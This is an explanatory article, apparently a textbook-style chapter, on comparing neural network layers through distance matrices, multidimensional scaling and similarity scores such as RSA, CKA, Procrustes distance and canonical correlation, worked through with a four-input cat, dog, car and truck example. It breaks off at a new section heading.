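# Comparing neural network representations with distance matrices and multidimensional scaling

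## Representations, distances and the two kinds of map

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label, by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, and each unit responds to the input with a number, its activation. Researchers often want to know whether two layers, or two whole networks, represent the same inputs in the same way. They may want to check whether two training runs of one design reached the same solution, or to compare a small network with a large one of a different design. A common approach is to measure how far apart a layer's responses are to a cat and a dog, to a cat and a car, and so on for every pair of inputs. Two layers with the same distances organise the inputs in the same way, even if their individual units respond differently. Principal component analysis (PCA) and multidimensional scaling (MDS),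 two techniques for drawing many-dimensional data in two or three dimensions, then turn the distances into a map.

### The activation matrix

The activations of a layer with n units, recorded for m inputs, form an activation matrix with one row per input and one column per unit. Each row is the layer's whole response to one input, and its n numbers can be treated as the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space. The layer's representation of the inputs is the set of these m points. It depends on the inputs as well as the network, so the same layer has a different representation for a new set of inputs. Kriegeskorte and Kievit, in *Representational geometry* (2013), describe brain regions in the same way, with a dimension for each neuron and a point for each object that a person or animal looks at.

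The number of columns, n, can be very large. Many image networks have convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position of the image and so produce a grid of responses for each filter. *Neural Networks as Paths Through the Space of Representations* (Lange, Kwok and colleagues, 2022) flattens such a layer into one row per input, so n is the height of the grid times its width times the number of filters. A 32-by-32 grid with 64 filters gives 65,536 columns.

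Subtracting one activation matrix from another is not a reliable way to compare them. If one layer has 64 units and the other 512, the matrices have different widths. Even if the widths match, column 7 of one matrix has no special connection with column 7 of the other, because training starts from random weights. Which unit learns which function depends on the random seed, the number that fixes those weights.

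The order of the units doesn't affect what a network computes. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) builds on the fact that different parameters can give a network the same function, and reordering units is the simplest case. If two units in a hidden layer swap places and keep their incoming and outgoing connections, every output stays the same. A layer of 100 units has 100! orderings, or about 10^158. Matching units is even harder between brains. Kriegeskorte (2009), in *Relating population-code representations between man, monkey, and computational models*, considers a precise neuron-to-neuron mapping unlikely even between corresponding regions in two members of the same species, and likens the fine detail to fingerprints.

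### Four inputs and three networks

For example, suppose four inputs (a cat, a dog, a car and a truck) go through three networks, A, B and C. The layer being compared has two units in A and C and three in B.

| Input | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| dog | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | (3, 0) |
| car | (0, 3) | (−1.8, 2.4, 0) | (0, 1) |
| truck | (1, 3) | (−1, 3, 0) | (3, 1) |

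B is a copy of A, rotated by about 37 degrees, with a third unit added that always outputs 0. The rotation changes the responses of individual units. The first unit of A gives 0, 1, 0, 1 for the four inputs and the second gives 0, 0, 3, 3, but no unit of B produces either pattern. The distances between all six pairs of inputs are nevertheless the same in A and B. For example, dog and car differ in A by 1 on the first unit and 3 on the second, so the distance between them is √(1 + 9) = √10, or about 3.16. In B they differ by 2.6, 1.8 and 0, and the distance is again √(6.76 + 3.24 + 0) = √10.

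This is no accident of the numbers. Write x and y for a layer's responses to two inputs. Their Euclidean distance, the ordinary straight-line kind, is the square root of the sum of squared differences, unit by unit. Reordering the units only reorders the terms of that sum. A silent unit adds zero. A constant shift of every response cancels when one subtracts y from x. Rotating or reflecting the whole set of points means multiplying each response by an orthogonal matrix Q, one for which QᵀQ is the identity matrix, and so

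‖Qx − Qy‖² = (x − y)ᵀQᵀQ(x − y) = (x − y)ᵀ(x − y) = ‖x − y‖².

The converse holds too, as the machine-learning researcher Christopher Olah pointed out in the essay *Visualizing Representations* (2015): two representations have the same distances only if one is a rigidly moved copy of the other. A table of Euclidean distances therefore drops the position and orientation of the points and keeps everything else about their shape. (Other choices of distance, such as one minus the correlation between two responses, drop somewhat different things.)

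Network C has the same width as A, and its units respond to the same contrasts, but the distances differ. In A, cat and car lie 3 apart and cat and dog only 1, so the wide gap separates animals from vehicles, and A emphasises what kind of thing the input is. In C, cat and dog lie 3 apart and cat and car only 1, so the wide gap separates the cat and the car from the dog and the truck. The cat and the car are the smaller members of their kinds, so one might say that C emphasises how big the input is for its kind.

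Networks A and C carry the same information. Multiplying A's first unit by 3 and dividing its second by 3 gives C, and either table is enough to identify all four inputs. Real recordings show a similar contrast. In work that Kriegeskorte and Kievit review, neuroscientists recorded from monkeys looking at faces of different people photographed from different angles. The responses of 121 neurons in the middle face patches, areas of visual cortex specialised for faces, clustered by angle of view. In a patch further forward, 158 neurons responded in similar ways to one person seen from different angles. The two sets of neurons differ in number and could not be paired up, but because the inputs were the same, the distances can be compared, and they clearly show the grouping change from view towards identity.

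### Which differences ought to count

Ignoring the order of units is easy to defend, since order makes no difference to the function. Ignoring rotation needs more justification. The usual argument is that the next layer can compute anything from the rotated responses that it could compute from the originals. That layer begins by multiplying its input x by a weight matrix W. If a rotation Q changes the input to Qx, replacing W with WQᵀ gives the same result, because WQᵀQx = Wx.

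A weight matrix can absorb the inverse of any invertible transformation, not just a rotation. This includes the stretch that turns A into C, so anyone who fully accepts the argument should call A and C the same. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), Kornblith and colleagues instead argue from intuition and the dynamics of training that a measure should ignore rotation, reflection and uniform scaling but respond to uneven stretching.

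*Soft Matching Distance* (2023), by contrast, proposes a measure that ignores the order of units but not rotation. The measure finds the best pairing between the units of two networks, and a unit can be shared among several partners when the widths differ. It picks up structure that the common rotation-insensitive measures miss. One good reason to count rotation as a difference is that most networks apply a nonlinear function to each unit separately, so the axes of the space are not as arbitrary as the weight-matrix argument suggests. In the example, a researcher interested in what single units respond to would want a measure that distinguishes A from B.

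The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) lists six main groups of transformations that researchers have treated as leaving a representation equivalent, and no choice among them is neutral. Using Euclidean distances means treating the arrangement of the inputs as important, including how strongly a layer separates them, while ignoring the role of individual units.

### Maps of inputs and maps of networks

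Distances between responses can be used to draw two kinds of map, which look alike but mean different things. In a map of inputs, each point is one input as a given layer represents it. For network A, the points form a 1-by-3 rectangle, with the animals at one end and the vehicles at the other. B gives the same rectangle, perhaps rotated, because its third unit contributes nothing. C also gives a 1-by-3 rectangle, but with the dog and the car swapped. Without labels, nobody could tell C's map from A's, so the method depends on knowing which row belongs to which input.

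In a map of networks, each point is a whole layer or network. In the example, the map has three points, with A and B at the same spot and C somewhere else. The cat and the truck do not appear on it. Lange and colleagues call it crucial to distinguish the distance between two responses inside a single layer from the distance between two layers with all inputs taken together. They mapped distances between layers for a 14-layer image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each point was one stage of the network, and lines joined successive stages into a path. They also added points for the raw pixels and the correct labels. Neither is a layer that the network learned, but the method can include them because it needs only a table with one row per photograph.

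In order, the steps are:

1. Choose a fixed set of m inputs and use the same set for every network.
2. Run the inputs through each network and record one layer's responses as an activation matrix.
3. Compute the distance between every pair of rows. This gives the first-level distance matrix, which has m rows and m columns however many units the layer has. Neuroscientists call it a representational dissimilarity matrix, or RDM.
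4. For a map of inputs, apply MDS to one first-level matrix, or PCA to the activation matrix.
5. For a map of networks, compare the networks two at a time and enter the results in a second-level distance matrix, with one row and one column per network. The comparison can use their first-level matrices or, with some measures, the activation matrices directly.
6. Apply MDS to the second-level matrix, and check how much the flat picture distorts the distances that went into it.

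The first-level matrix grows quickly, since m inputs make m(m − 1)/2 pairs. Four inputs have 6 distances and a thousand have 499,500. A table that large is hard to inspect by eye. Its appearance also depends on the order of the inputs, as Kriegeskorte and Kievit note, while a map does not depend on that order.

### Origins

In 1970, before the networks discussed here existed, the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman asked in what sense a mental representation could resemble its object. A person can think of a square without anything in their head being square, so Shepard and Chipman proposed looking for the resemblance in the relations between representations. Whatever represents a square should be closer to whatever represents a rectangle than to whatever represents a flash of green light. They called this correspondence between the relations among objects and the relations among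 their representations a second-order isomorphism. Psychologists were already using MDS to recover a spatial arrangement from people's judgements of similarity.

The step to artificial networks came out of a dispute in philosophy. Paul Churchland had suggested that the meaning of a network's internal state lies in its position relative to other states. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore replied in 1992 that this gives no way to tell when states in two networks mean the same thing, because the networks' spaces have different dimensions and nothing matches a dimension of one to a dimension of the other. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, answered that the dimensions need not match as long as the distances do. They computed the Euclidean distances between all pairs of hidden-layer responses in each network and correlated the two lists. The correlation is unaffected by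 differences in overall scale.

They tried this on small networks that learned to sort 627 colour samples into five named colours. Some networks received the measured light spectrum as decimals, binary digits or a pattern of overlapping bumps, and others received only the sample's number in a list ordered by colour. With three hidden units, networks with the same encoding but different random starting weights correlated above 0.87. Networks trained on the first three encodings correlated above 0.8 with one another. In a second experiment, networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn, while those with three to ten correlated at 0.934 on average within each encoding. By comparison, the correlation between the hidden layer and its own input was 0.232 for the spectrum in decimals.

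Laakso and Cottrell, who published a fuller account in 2000, concluded that individuals with different senses and different numbers of neurons may represent the world similarly. The evidence is good for different numbers of units, though only within a very simple task, and weaker for different senses. Two of the three encodings that agreed, the decimals and the bumps, were almost perfectly correlated before any training. In the second experiment, networks trained on the spectrum and on the list numbers correlated at only about 0.3, which Laakso and Cottrell attributed to shorter training. Any network that learns five colour names must also separate the samples into five groups, and that alone raises the correlation between two successful networks.

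The standard term for comparing two systems by correlating their first-level distance matrices, representational similarity analysis (RSA), comes from neuroscience. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, Marieke Mur and Peter Bandettini wanted to test computer models of vision against brain scans, but could not tell which unit of a model corresponded to which voxel, the small block of tissue that a scanner measures. In *Representational similarity analysis* (2008), they instead compared distance matrices, one for each model and brain region, all computed from the same pictures. They also applied MDS a second time, to the matrices themselves, to produce a map with both brain regions and models as points.

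Olah arrived at much the same construction from machine learning, and mentioned in a footnote to *Visualizing Representations* that he had heard neuroscientists might use something similar. He started from networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Looking at the representations from each training run separately taught him little, so he flattened each network's distance matrix into a vector and treated the vectors as data points. He then mapped them with t-SNE, a technique designed to keep each point near its closest neighbours. Geoffrey Hinton named the combination "meta-SNE". Olah hoped that researchers would watch a network move across such a map during training and notice when it drifted towards runs that had gone wrong, but he did not test this. He also says that a t-SNE plot is informative only about which points are neighbours, so a wide gap between two groups of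 networks need not mean a large difference. MDS is designed to preserve long distances as well as short ones, so it is the better choice for judging how far apart two networks are.

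## From activations to a distance matrix

Before computing a first-level distance matrix, a researcher must choose the inputs, the layer, a way to handle image positions or text tokens, and a distance measure. Each choice can change which inputs are close together, and therefore which networks appear similar.

### Choosing the inputs

A poor choice of inputs can hide a difference between networks. If the earlier example had used only the cat and the truck, networks A and C would have looked identical, because those two inputs lie √10 apart in both. The set should therefore include inputs that differ in the ways the researcher cares about, in reasonably balanced numbers. In *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) used 1,000 test photographs, 100 from each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. For AlexNet, an image classifier that takes larger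 photographs, they gathered a new set of 1,000 from the same classes. Because the photographs differ, researchers cannot compare AlexNet's matrices with the others entry by entry.

A large input set may have to be split to keep the number of distances manageable. Mishra and Lotter (2025), in *Comparing Computational Pathology Foundation Models using Representational Similarity Analysis*, compared six models that analyse microscope images of tumour tissue, using 50 small patches from each of 1,000 slides. A single matrix for all 50,000 patches would hold about 1.25 billion distances, so they split the patches into five batches of 10,000, which need about 250 million distances in total. No slide appeared in more than one batch, so the spread across batches gives a rough measure of uncertainty. For the two most similar models, the correlation between their matrices ranged from 0.531 to 0.575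 across batches. In all six models, patches from one slide tended to lie closer together than patches from different slides, a pattern that can only be detected with more than one patch per slide.

### Layers, positions and tokens

"Layer" can refer to several places in a network. Most current language models are transformers, which pass a text through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention step, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward step, which processes each position separately. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) compares 25 small language models and records activations after each of their twelve blocks. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) records activations at 11 sites within every block, so a model with 32 blocks would yield 352 activation matrices.

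For a convolutional layer, the main alternative to flattening is pooling, which replaces a filter's responses over a region with their average or maximum. Suppose a filter's responses form a 2-by-2 grid, with 4 at the top left for one photograph, 4 at the bottom right for another, and 0 everywhere else. After flattening, the distance between the photographs is √32, or about 5.7. After either kind of pooling over the whole grid, the distance is 0, which is reasonable if an object's position should not count. A third photograph with a response of 1 at all four positions has the same average as the first two but a lower maximum, so only max-pooling separates it from them.

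Janik (2019), in *Explaining the Human Visual Brain Challenge 2019*, tested how much pooling best matched the distance matrices of image networks to those of human brains. Max-pooling each layer to a 5-by-5 grid worked best for early visual cortex, and a 2-by-2 grid worked best for inferior temporal cortex, a later area involved in recognising objects. Average pooling with the same settings did much worse. Because these results come from matching networks to brains, they don't show which pooling is best for comparing two networks.

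For text, the equivalent choice is whether a row stands for a token (a word or piece of a word) or a whole text. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* uses one row per token, which works when comparing sites within one model. Different model families often split the same text into different tokens, and then the rows of their matrices don't match up. Using one row per text avoids this problem. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which compares 14 models, uses the activations at the last token of each problem. This suits models that process text from left to right, because only the last position can draw on the whole text. The other common option is to average the activations over all tokens.

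### Three distances

Write xᵢ for the activation of unit i in response x, x·y for the sum of the products xᵢyᵢ, ‖x‖ for the length of x, and x̄ for the average of x over all units. The three usual distances are:

- Euclidean: √Σ(xᵢ − yᵢ)²
- cosine: 1 − x·y / (‖x‖‖y‖)
- correlation: 1 − (x − x̄)·(y − ȳ) / (‖x − x̄‖‖y − ȳ‖)

With Euclidean distance, the matrix for network A, and also for its rotated copy B, is:

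| A | cat | dog | car | truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0 | 1 | 3 | √10 |
| dog | 1 | 0 | √10 | 3 |
| car | 3 | √10 | 0 | 1 |
| truck | √10 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The matrix for network C is:

| C | cat | dog | car | truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0 | 3 | 1 | √10 |
| dog | 3 | 0 | √10 | 1 |
| car | 1 | √10 | 0 | 3 |
| truck | √10 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Cosine distance depends only on the angle between two responses, measured from the origin, where every activation is 0. It doesn't depend on the strength of either response, so doubling every activation for the truck doesn't change it. Adding the same vector to every response leaves Euclidean distances unchanged but can change cosine distances, because it moves the points relative to the origin. Correlation distance is cosine distance computed after subtracting each response's mean across units, so it depends on neither the strength of a response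 nor its overall level.

Subtracting that average makes correlation distance sensitive to rotation, as Mehrer and colleagues point out. The dog and the truck have a Euclidean distance of 3 and a cosine distance of 0.68 in both A and B, but their correlation distance is 2 in A and 0.96 in B. Cosine and correlation distance are both undefined for any pair that includes the cat, because its response is all zeros and has no direction.

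### Problems with correlation distance

Correlation distance is very common in neuroscience, and there is a good reason to use it for brain scans. A voxel averages the activity of many neurons, which exaggerates changes in their overall level and cancels much of the other variation. Correlation distance subtracts the average over voxels, which helps correct this imbalance. The imbalance doesn't arise when a researcher records every unit of an artificial network.

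Janik describes two faults that can affect networks. One is that silent units, which always output zero, change the correlation distance. Adding one silent unit to A, without any rotation, reduces the distance between the dog and the truck from 2 to 1.19, and adding ten reduces it to 0.76. Each silent unit pulls the responses' averages closer to zero, so subtracting them has less effect, and with enough silent units the result approaches the cosine distance of 0.68. Silent units can occur in practice because many networks use rectified linear units, which output zero whenever their input is negative, and some may never become active on the chosen inputs.

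Correlation distance can also miss a signal shared by all units. Suppose every unit's activation is about +1 for one image and about −1 for another, with small random deviations. The images are easy to tell apart, but subtracting each image's average across units leaves only the deviations to determine the distance. Janik suggests subtracting each unit's average over all images instead. In this example, that leaves the activations near +1 and −1, so the cosine distance between the images is close to its maximum of 2. Mehrer and colleagues tried the same subtraction, and it slightly increased the agreement between networks trained from different seeds. However, it makes the distance between two inputs depend on which other inputs are in the set.

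Mishra and Lotter chose Euclidean distance for another reason, which is how it handles noise, following recent recommendations from neuroscience. If neither of two inputs activates a brain area, both recordings contain only noise. The recordings are then roughly uncorrelated, so their correlation distance is about 1, as if the two inputs were quite different. Their Euclidean distance stays small if the noise is small. Noise still biases Euclidean distance upward, because random errors push points apart and make even identical responses look different. With repeated recordings, researchers can remove this bias by multiplying the difference found in one repeat by the difference found in another, instead of squaring a single difference.

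The argument from noise is weaker for artificial networks, which normally give the same activations for the same input. But correlation distance still magnifies tiny differences between weak responses. If the strength of a response matters, Euclidean distance is the better default. Otherwise, it makes more sense to subtract each unit's average and then use cosine distance.

### A few very large units

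Euclidean distance squares each unit's difference, so units with large values contribute far more to the distance than the rest. Suppose network A gains a third unit with a value of 20 for the truck and 0 for everything else. The truck is now 20.2 from the cat, 20.2 from the dog and 20.0 from the car, while the other three distances are still 1, 3 and √10. The new unit contributes 97% of the sum of all squared distances. On a map, the cat, the dog and the car would be close together and the truck would be far away.

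Adding the same unit to C is more worrying, because it makes two quite different representations look almost identical. The correlation between the distances in A and C is −0.38 without the unit, because the two networks emphasise different things, and 0.99 with it.

Real language models have units like this, which Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) call "rogue dimensions" in *All Bark and No Bite*. They examined four models (GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet), each with 768 units per layer. They calculated how much each unit contributed to the average cosine similarity (one minus the cosine distance) across 500,000 random pairs of Wikipedia tokens. In XLNet's layer 11, a single unit contributed 99.6%. In XLNet's final layer, one unit averaged 180, while the others averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

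A unit whose value is always 180 makes all tokens look similar, but it may not determine which pairs are more similar than others. To test this, they removed the units that contributed most to similarity and measured how much of the variance in the original similarities the new ones explained. The new similarities explained only 4.6% in BERT's layer 11 after they removed one unit, and 23% in GPT-2's final layer after they removed three. In word2vec, an older method that gives each word a fixed vector, the new similarities still explained 99.8% after they removed one dimension. Euclidean distance led to similar conclusions.

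These units affect the models' predictions much less than they affect the distances. Setting them to zero barely changed the predictions of GPT-2 and XLNet, although the mismatch was smaller in BERT. Many of them responded mainly to full stops or to the first position in the text. A matrix that they dominate is therefore a poor summary of what the layer contributes to the output.

Recent models can have far larger values. In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran 24 models from eight families on the same 5,000 texts. Twenty of the models had "massive activations", meaning values above 100 that are also more than 1,000 times the median for the same token. The largest value in the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 was 696,320, in a token whose median was 31. The Qwen3.5 model of the same size peaked at only about 170 in the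 layer they examined, so size alone does not predict how large a model's activations get.

Massive activations appear in the same few units whatever the text, and often on the first token, according to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026). Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* that the first token's response in the middle layers of several models was 1,000 to 10,000 times its usual length. They prove that one sufficiently long row makes the whole activation matrix nearly one-dimensional. A first row 1,000 times as long as each of 1,000 others would hold 99.9% of the matrix's sum of squares. When they removed the feed-forward step that creates the spike in Llama 3 8B, the first token stayed within twice the length of the others, and the matrix did not collapse towards one dimension.

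Averaging over tokens can still make distances depend on text length if the average includes the first token. In a model that reads from left to right and always starts with the same marker, the marker's activation vector is identical for every text. If that vector is 1,000 times as long as a typical one, it adds 100 times the typical vector length to the average of a ten-token text and 50 times to that of a twenty-token text. The two averages then lie about 50 typical vector lengths apart because the texts have different numbers of tokens. Leaving out the first token is a simple precaution.

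Two studies of Llama 3 8B appear to disagree, probably because they recorded different tokens. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that activations reach only 30 to 40, whereas Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found huge values for the first token in almost every layer. *Model Internal Sleuthing* also found activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. In models with such large values, one or two principal components can explain 50 to 90% of the variance. Image transformers have a similar problem. *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* (2025) finds tokens with one very large channel that are similar even when they come from different photographs.

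### Standardising and other remedies

The usual remedy is to standardise each unit, which means subtracting its average over the inputs and dividing by its standard deviation. Timkey and van Schijndel tested this by comparing the models' word similarities with people's ratings. Standardising improved the match in almost every layer, except the early layers of BERT. The last layers seemed to represent word meaning badly before standardising, but did about as well as the middle ones afterwards. Subtracting only the average was not enough in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the largest units also vary a lot. Replacing activations with their ranks helped everywhere, though often less than standardising.

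Standardising discards information too, as the four-input example shows. In A, the first unit's values differ by 1 and the second's by 3, and in C these differences are swapped. Dividing by the standard deviation makes all of them equal to 2, so A and C become identical. A and B had the same distances before standardising, but they no longer match, because the cat and the dog are now 2 apart in A and 0.95 apart in B. Distances between standardised activations are unaffected by uneven stretching along the units but change under rotation, which is the reverse of Euclidean distance on the raw activations. Standardising is a good choice when a few units are known to dominate the rest, but it is a bad default.

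Other remedies remove only the largest contributors. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) drops the five units with the highest variance, and *Language, Not Code Abstraction* repeats its comparisons without the leading principal components to check whether the result depends on them.

*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) offers a way to tell when such steps are necessary. Parupudi tested 19 similarity measures on 19 models that turn sentences into vectors, scoring each measure by its agreement with human labels. In ten models, no single unit held more than 1% of the total variance, and the best alternative beat cosine similarity by only 0.001 on average. In the other nine, the average margin was 0.055, and the best alternatives were measures based on ranks or absolute differences, which are less sensitive to large values. Removing the dominant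 directions from those nine models restored most of cosine's performance. As Parupudi notes, this also removes any other information in those directions, so it makes sense to report results both with and without them.

### Crowded distances and category averages

Even with no dominant units, distances in high-dimensional spaces tend to be nearly equal. Lopez Fune (2026), in *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces*, gives the standard derivation. The squared distance between two random responses is a sum of n terms, one per unit. If the terms are independent with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the sum is about nμ, and it varies by about σ√n. Taking the square root gives a typical distance of √(nμ) with a standard deviation of about σ/(2√μ), which does not depend on n. The relative spread is therefore

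σ / (2μ√n),

which shrinks as units are added. If each activation follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, then μ = 2 and σ = √8. With 100 units, distances are about 14 with a standard deviation of 1. With 10,000 units they are about 141, still with a standard deviation of 1. Cosine similarities crowd together in the same way, around zero.

The effect occurs in real networks, but it is weaker than the number of units suggests because the units are not independent. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) measured Euclidean distances between the language model Pythia's representations of passages from books. Every distance was above 15, and only two were below 20.

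Crowding can hide real structure. Suppose a layer has 10,000 independent units of this kind, and the true centres of the cats and the dogs lie 20 apart. Two cats typically lie √20,000 ≈ 141.4 apart, and a cat and a dog √20,400 ≈ 142.8 apart. The difference is 1.4, or about 1%, and individual distances vary by about 1, so many cats will lie closer to a particular dog than to another cat.

Averaging responses over many images makes the difference between categories much clearer. The average response to 100 cat images has a tenth of the random variation of the response to a single one. Two averages from different sets of 100 cats would lie about 14 apart, whereas an average for cats and an average for dogs would lie about 24.5 apart. Researchers therefore sometimes compute one average response per category and measure the distances between these averages. For the 1,000 photographs of Mehrer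 and colleagues, this reduces 499,500 distances to 45, and those 45 match much better across networks trained from different seeds.

Distances between category averages show how a layer arranges the categories, but not how it arranges the items within each category. In network A, the average animal is (0.5, 0) and the average vehicle is (0.5, 3), so the only remaining distance is 3. In network C, it is 1. The averages don't show the contrast between the cat and the dog, which in C is larger than the contrast between animals and vehicles.

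Category averages can also mislead when compared by cosine distance, a problem that *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) points out after finding the error in an earlier version of the same work. Suppose K category averages have about the same length L after their overall mean is subtracted. They then sum to zero, so the squared length of their sum is also zero. That squared length consists of K terms equal to L² and K(K − 1) dot products between different averages. The average cosine similarity between categories must therefore be about −1/(K − 1), whatever the network has learned. With ten categories it is about −0.11, even in an untrained network, so only the differences between pairs of categories can be informative.

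## Measuring how far apart two distance matrices are

A map of networks requires one number for every pair of networks. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* lists more than thirty ways to compute this number, which can give very different results. The table below gives five common scores for networks A and C from the four-input example. It also includes a new network, D, whose responses to the cat, the dog, the car and the truck are (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). These points form a square, so D gives equal weight to the two contrasts that A and C weight differently.

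| Score | Changes it ignores | A and C | A and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation of distances | rotation, reflection, shift, uniform scaling, a constant added to every distance | −0.38 | 0.56 |
| Spearman correlation of distances | anything that keeps the distances in the same order | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| CKA | rotation, reflection, shift, uniform scaling | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| Procrustes cosine | rotation, reflection, shift, uniform scaling | 0.60 | 0.89 |
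| Mean canonical correlation | any invertible linear transformation, shift | 1 | 1 |

All five scores are 1 for A and its rotated copy B, provided the distances are Euclidean.

### Correlating the distances

RSA lists the m(m − 1)/2 distances above the diagonal of each first-level matrix, using the same order for both, and correlates the two lists. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of similarity measures, splits the method into an inner function, which compares two responses within a network, and an outer function, which compares the two lists. The distance measures in the previous section are inner functions, and the usual outer functions are Pearson and Spearman correlation.

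In the order cat–dog, cat–car, cat–truck, dog–car, dog–truck, car–truck, the list for A is 1, 3, √10, √10, 3, 1 and the list for C is 3, 1, √10, √10, 1, 3. Both have an average of 2.39. For each pair of inputs, Pearson correlation multiplies the deviation from the average in one list by the deviation in the other, then adds up the products. Four pairs are further apart than average in one network and closer than average in the other, and each contributes −0.85. The other two, cat–truck and dog–car, are further apart than average in both networks and contribute +0.60 each. The total is −2.20, and dividing it by 5.80, the sum of squared deviations in either list, gives a correlation of −0.38.

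Spearman correlation first replaces the distances with their ranks. The two 1s share rank 1.5, the two 3s share rank 3.5 and the two √10s share rank 5.5. In ranks, the step from 3 to √10 is as large as the step from 1 to 3, although the actual difference is about a twelfth the size. Agreement about the two longest distances therefore counts for much more, and the score rises to 0.50.

Ranks are useful when the distances in two systems have no common scale, as with a brain scan and a computer model, but they discard how much the distances differ. If A's rectangle measured 1 by 2 instead of 1 by 3, the Spearman correlation between its distances and the original ones would still be 1. There is less reason to discard this information when comparing two artificial networks, because their distances are exact.

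### CKA and its relation to RSA

CKA compares Gram matrices instead of distances. Let X and Y be the two activation matrices after subtracting each unit's average over the inputs. The Gram matrix XXᵀ has an entry for every pair of inputs, which is positive if their responses lie in similar directions from the average response and negative if they lie in opposite directions. CKA treats XXᵀ and YYᵀ as two long lists of numbers and takes the cosine similarity between them. An equivalent formula uses products between units:

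CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. For A and C, the only non-zero entries of XᵀY are two 3s. Those of XᵀX are 1 and 9, and those of YᵀY are 9 and 1. CKA is therefore (9 + 9)/(√82 × √82) = 18/82, or 0.22.

Although the Pearson correlation is negative, this is positive because of the diagonal of the Gram matrix. Each diagonal entry is a response's squared distance from the average response, so it can't be negative. In the comparison of A and C, the four diagonal entries add 25 to the numerator and the other twelve subtract 7. A distance matrix has only zeros on its diagonal, and RSA leaves them out.

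Williams (2024), in *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis*, showed that RSA and CKA are nearly the same, though researchers had treated them as separate methods for several years. Centring two matrices of squared Euclidean distances (subtracting the average of each row and column, then adding back the overall average) and comparing them by cosine similarity gives exactly the CKA value. This is because centring turns each matrix into −2 times the centred Gram matrix, a step that classical MDS also uses.

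Without the centring, the cosine similarity between the squared distances of A and C is 0.65 instead of 0.22. Distances are never negative, so even two unrelated matrices tend to have a cosine similarity well above 0. *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* (Williams, 2025) gives an example with three inputs in two dimensions for which CKA is 0 and the uncentred score is 1/3, the lowest possible for three points in a plane. Pearson correlation partly solves this by subtracting a single average from all the distances.

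The formula above is linear CKA, the most common version. Other versions replace the inner product with a different kernel, or measure of similarity. Using the Gaussian kernel exp(−d²/ℓ), where d is the distance between two responses, is equivalent to replacing each squared distance with 2 − 2exp(−d²/ℓ). This levels off at 2, so if ℓ is small, all distant pairs count as equally distant and the score depends mostly on which inputs are close together. Cloos, Yang and Cueva (2024) counted at least 12 variants of CKA, so a reported value is hard to interpret unless the paper names the kernel and the estimator.

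### Procrustes distance and canonical correlation

Procrustes distance comes from the statistical study of shape. It is the smallest value of ‖X − YQ‖ over all orthogonal matrices Q, which means rotating or reflecting one set of points to fit the other as closely as possible and measuring what is left. If one layer has fewer units, silent units can fill the gap. No search is necessary, because the answer depends only on the singular values σ₁, σ₂, … of XᵀY, the factors by which that matrix stretches space along its main directions:

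min ‖X − YQ‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2(σ₁ + σ₂ + …).

For A and C, this is 10 + 10 − 2(3 + 3) = 8, so the distance is √8, or about 2.83. A is already in the best orientation. Rotating its rectangle by a quarter turn would make the two outlines coincide, but the inputs would be on the wrong corners. If the turn is anticlockwise, for example, A's cat lies on C's dog and A's dog on C's truck, and the squared error is 20 instead of 8.

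This distance depends on the overall scale of the activations. Dividing the sum of the singular values by ‖X‖ ‖Y‖ removes the scale and gives the Procrustes cosine, which is 6/10 = 0.60 for A and C.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) allows much more flexible matching. It finds a weighted sum of the units in one network and a weighted sum of the units in the other whose values across the inputs correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds a second pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. A's first unit gives 0, 1, 0, 1 and C's gives 0, 3, 0, 3, which correlate perfectly. The second units also correlate perfectly, so the mean canonical correlation is 1.

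That flexibility makes CCA unreliable when there are many units and few inputs. A layer with at least m − 1 independent units can reproduce any pattern of values over m inputs once a constant is added, so two such layers have canonical correlations of 1 regardless of what they have learned. CCA also gives weak directions the same importance as strong ones. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) notes that when the directions in an activation matrix differ greatly in strength, small disturbances can change the result a lot.

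*Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) defines a score that interpolates between the two methods. Its setting α runs from 0, which gives the mean canonical correlation, to 1, which gives the Procrustes cosine. At α = 0.5, the score for A and C is 0.80.

They also point out that rotating the flattened activations of a convolutional layer can mix different positions in the image, so two layers with quite different spatial patterns may count as identical. Their alternative is to treat each position in each image as a separate row and allow only the filters to mix. This is usually better when the location of a response matters, and it takes less computation.

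### Same information, different weights

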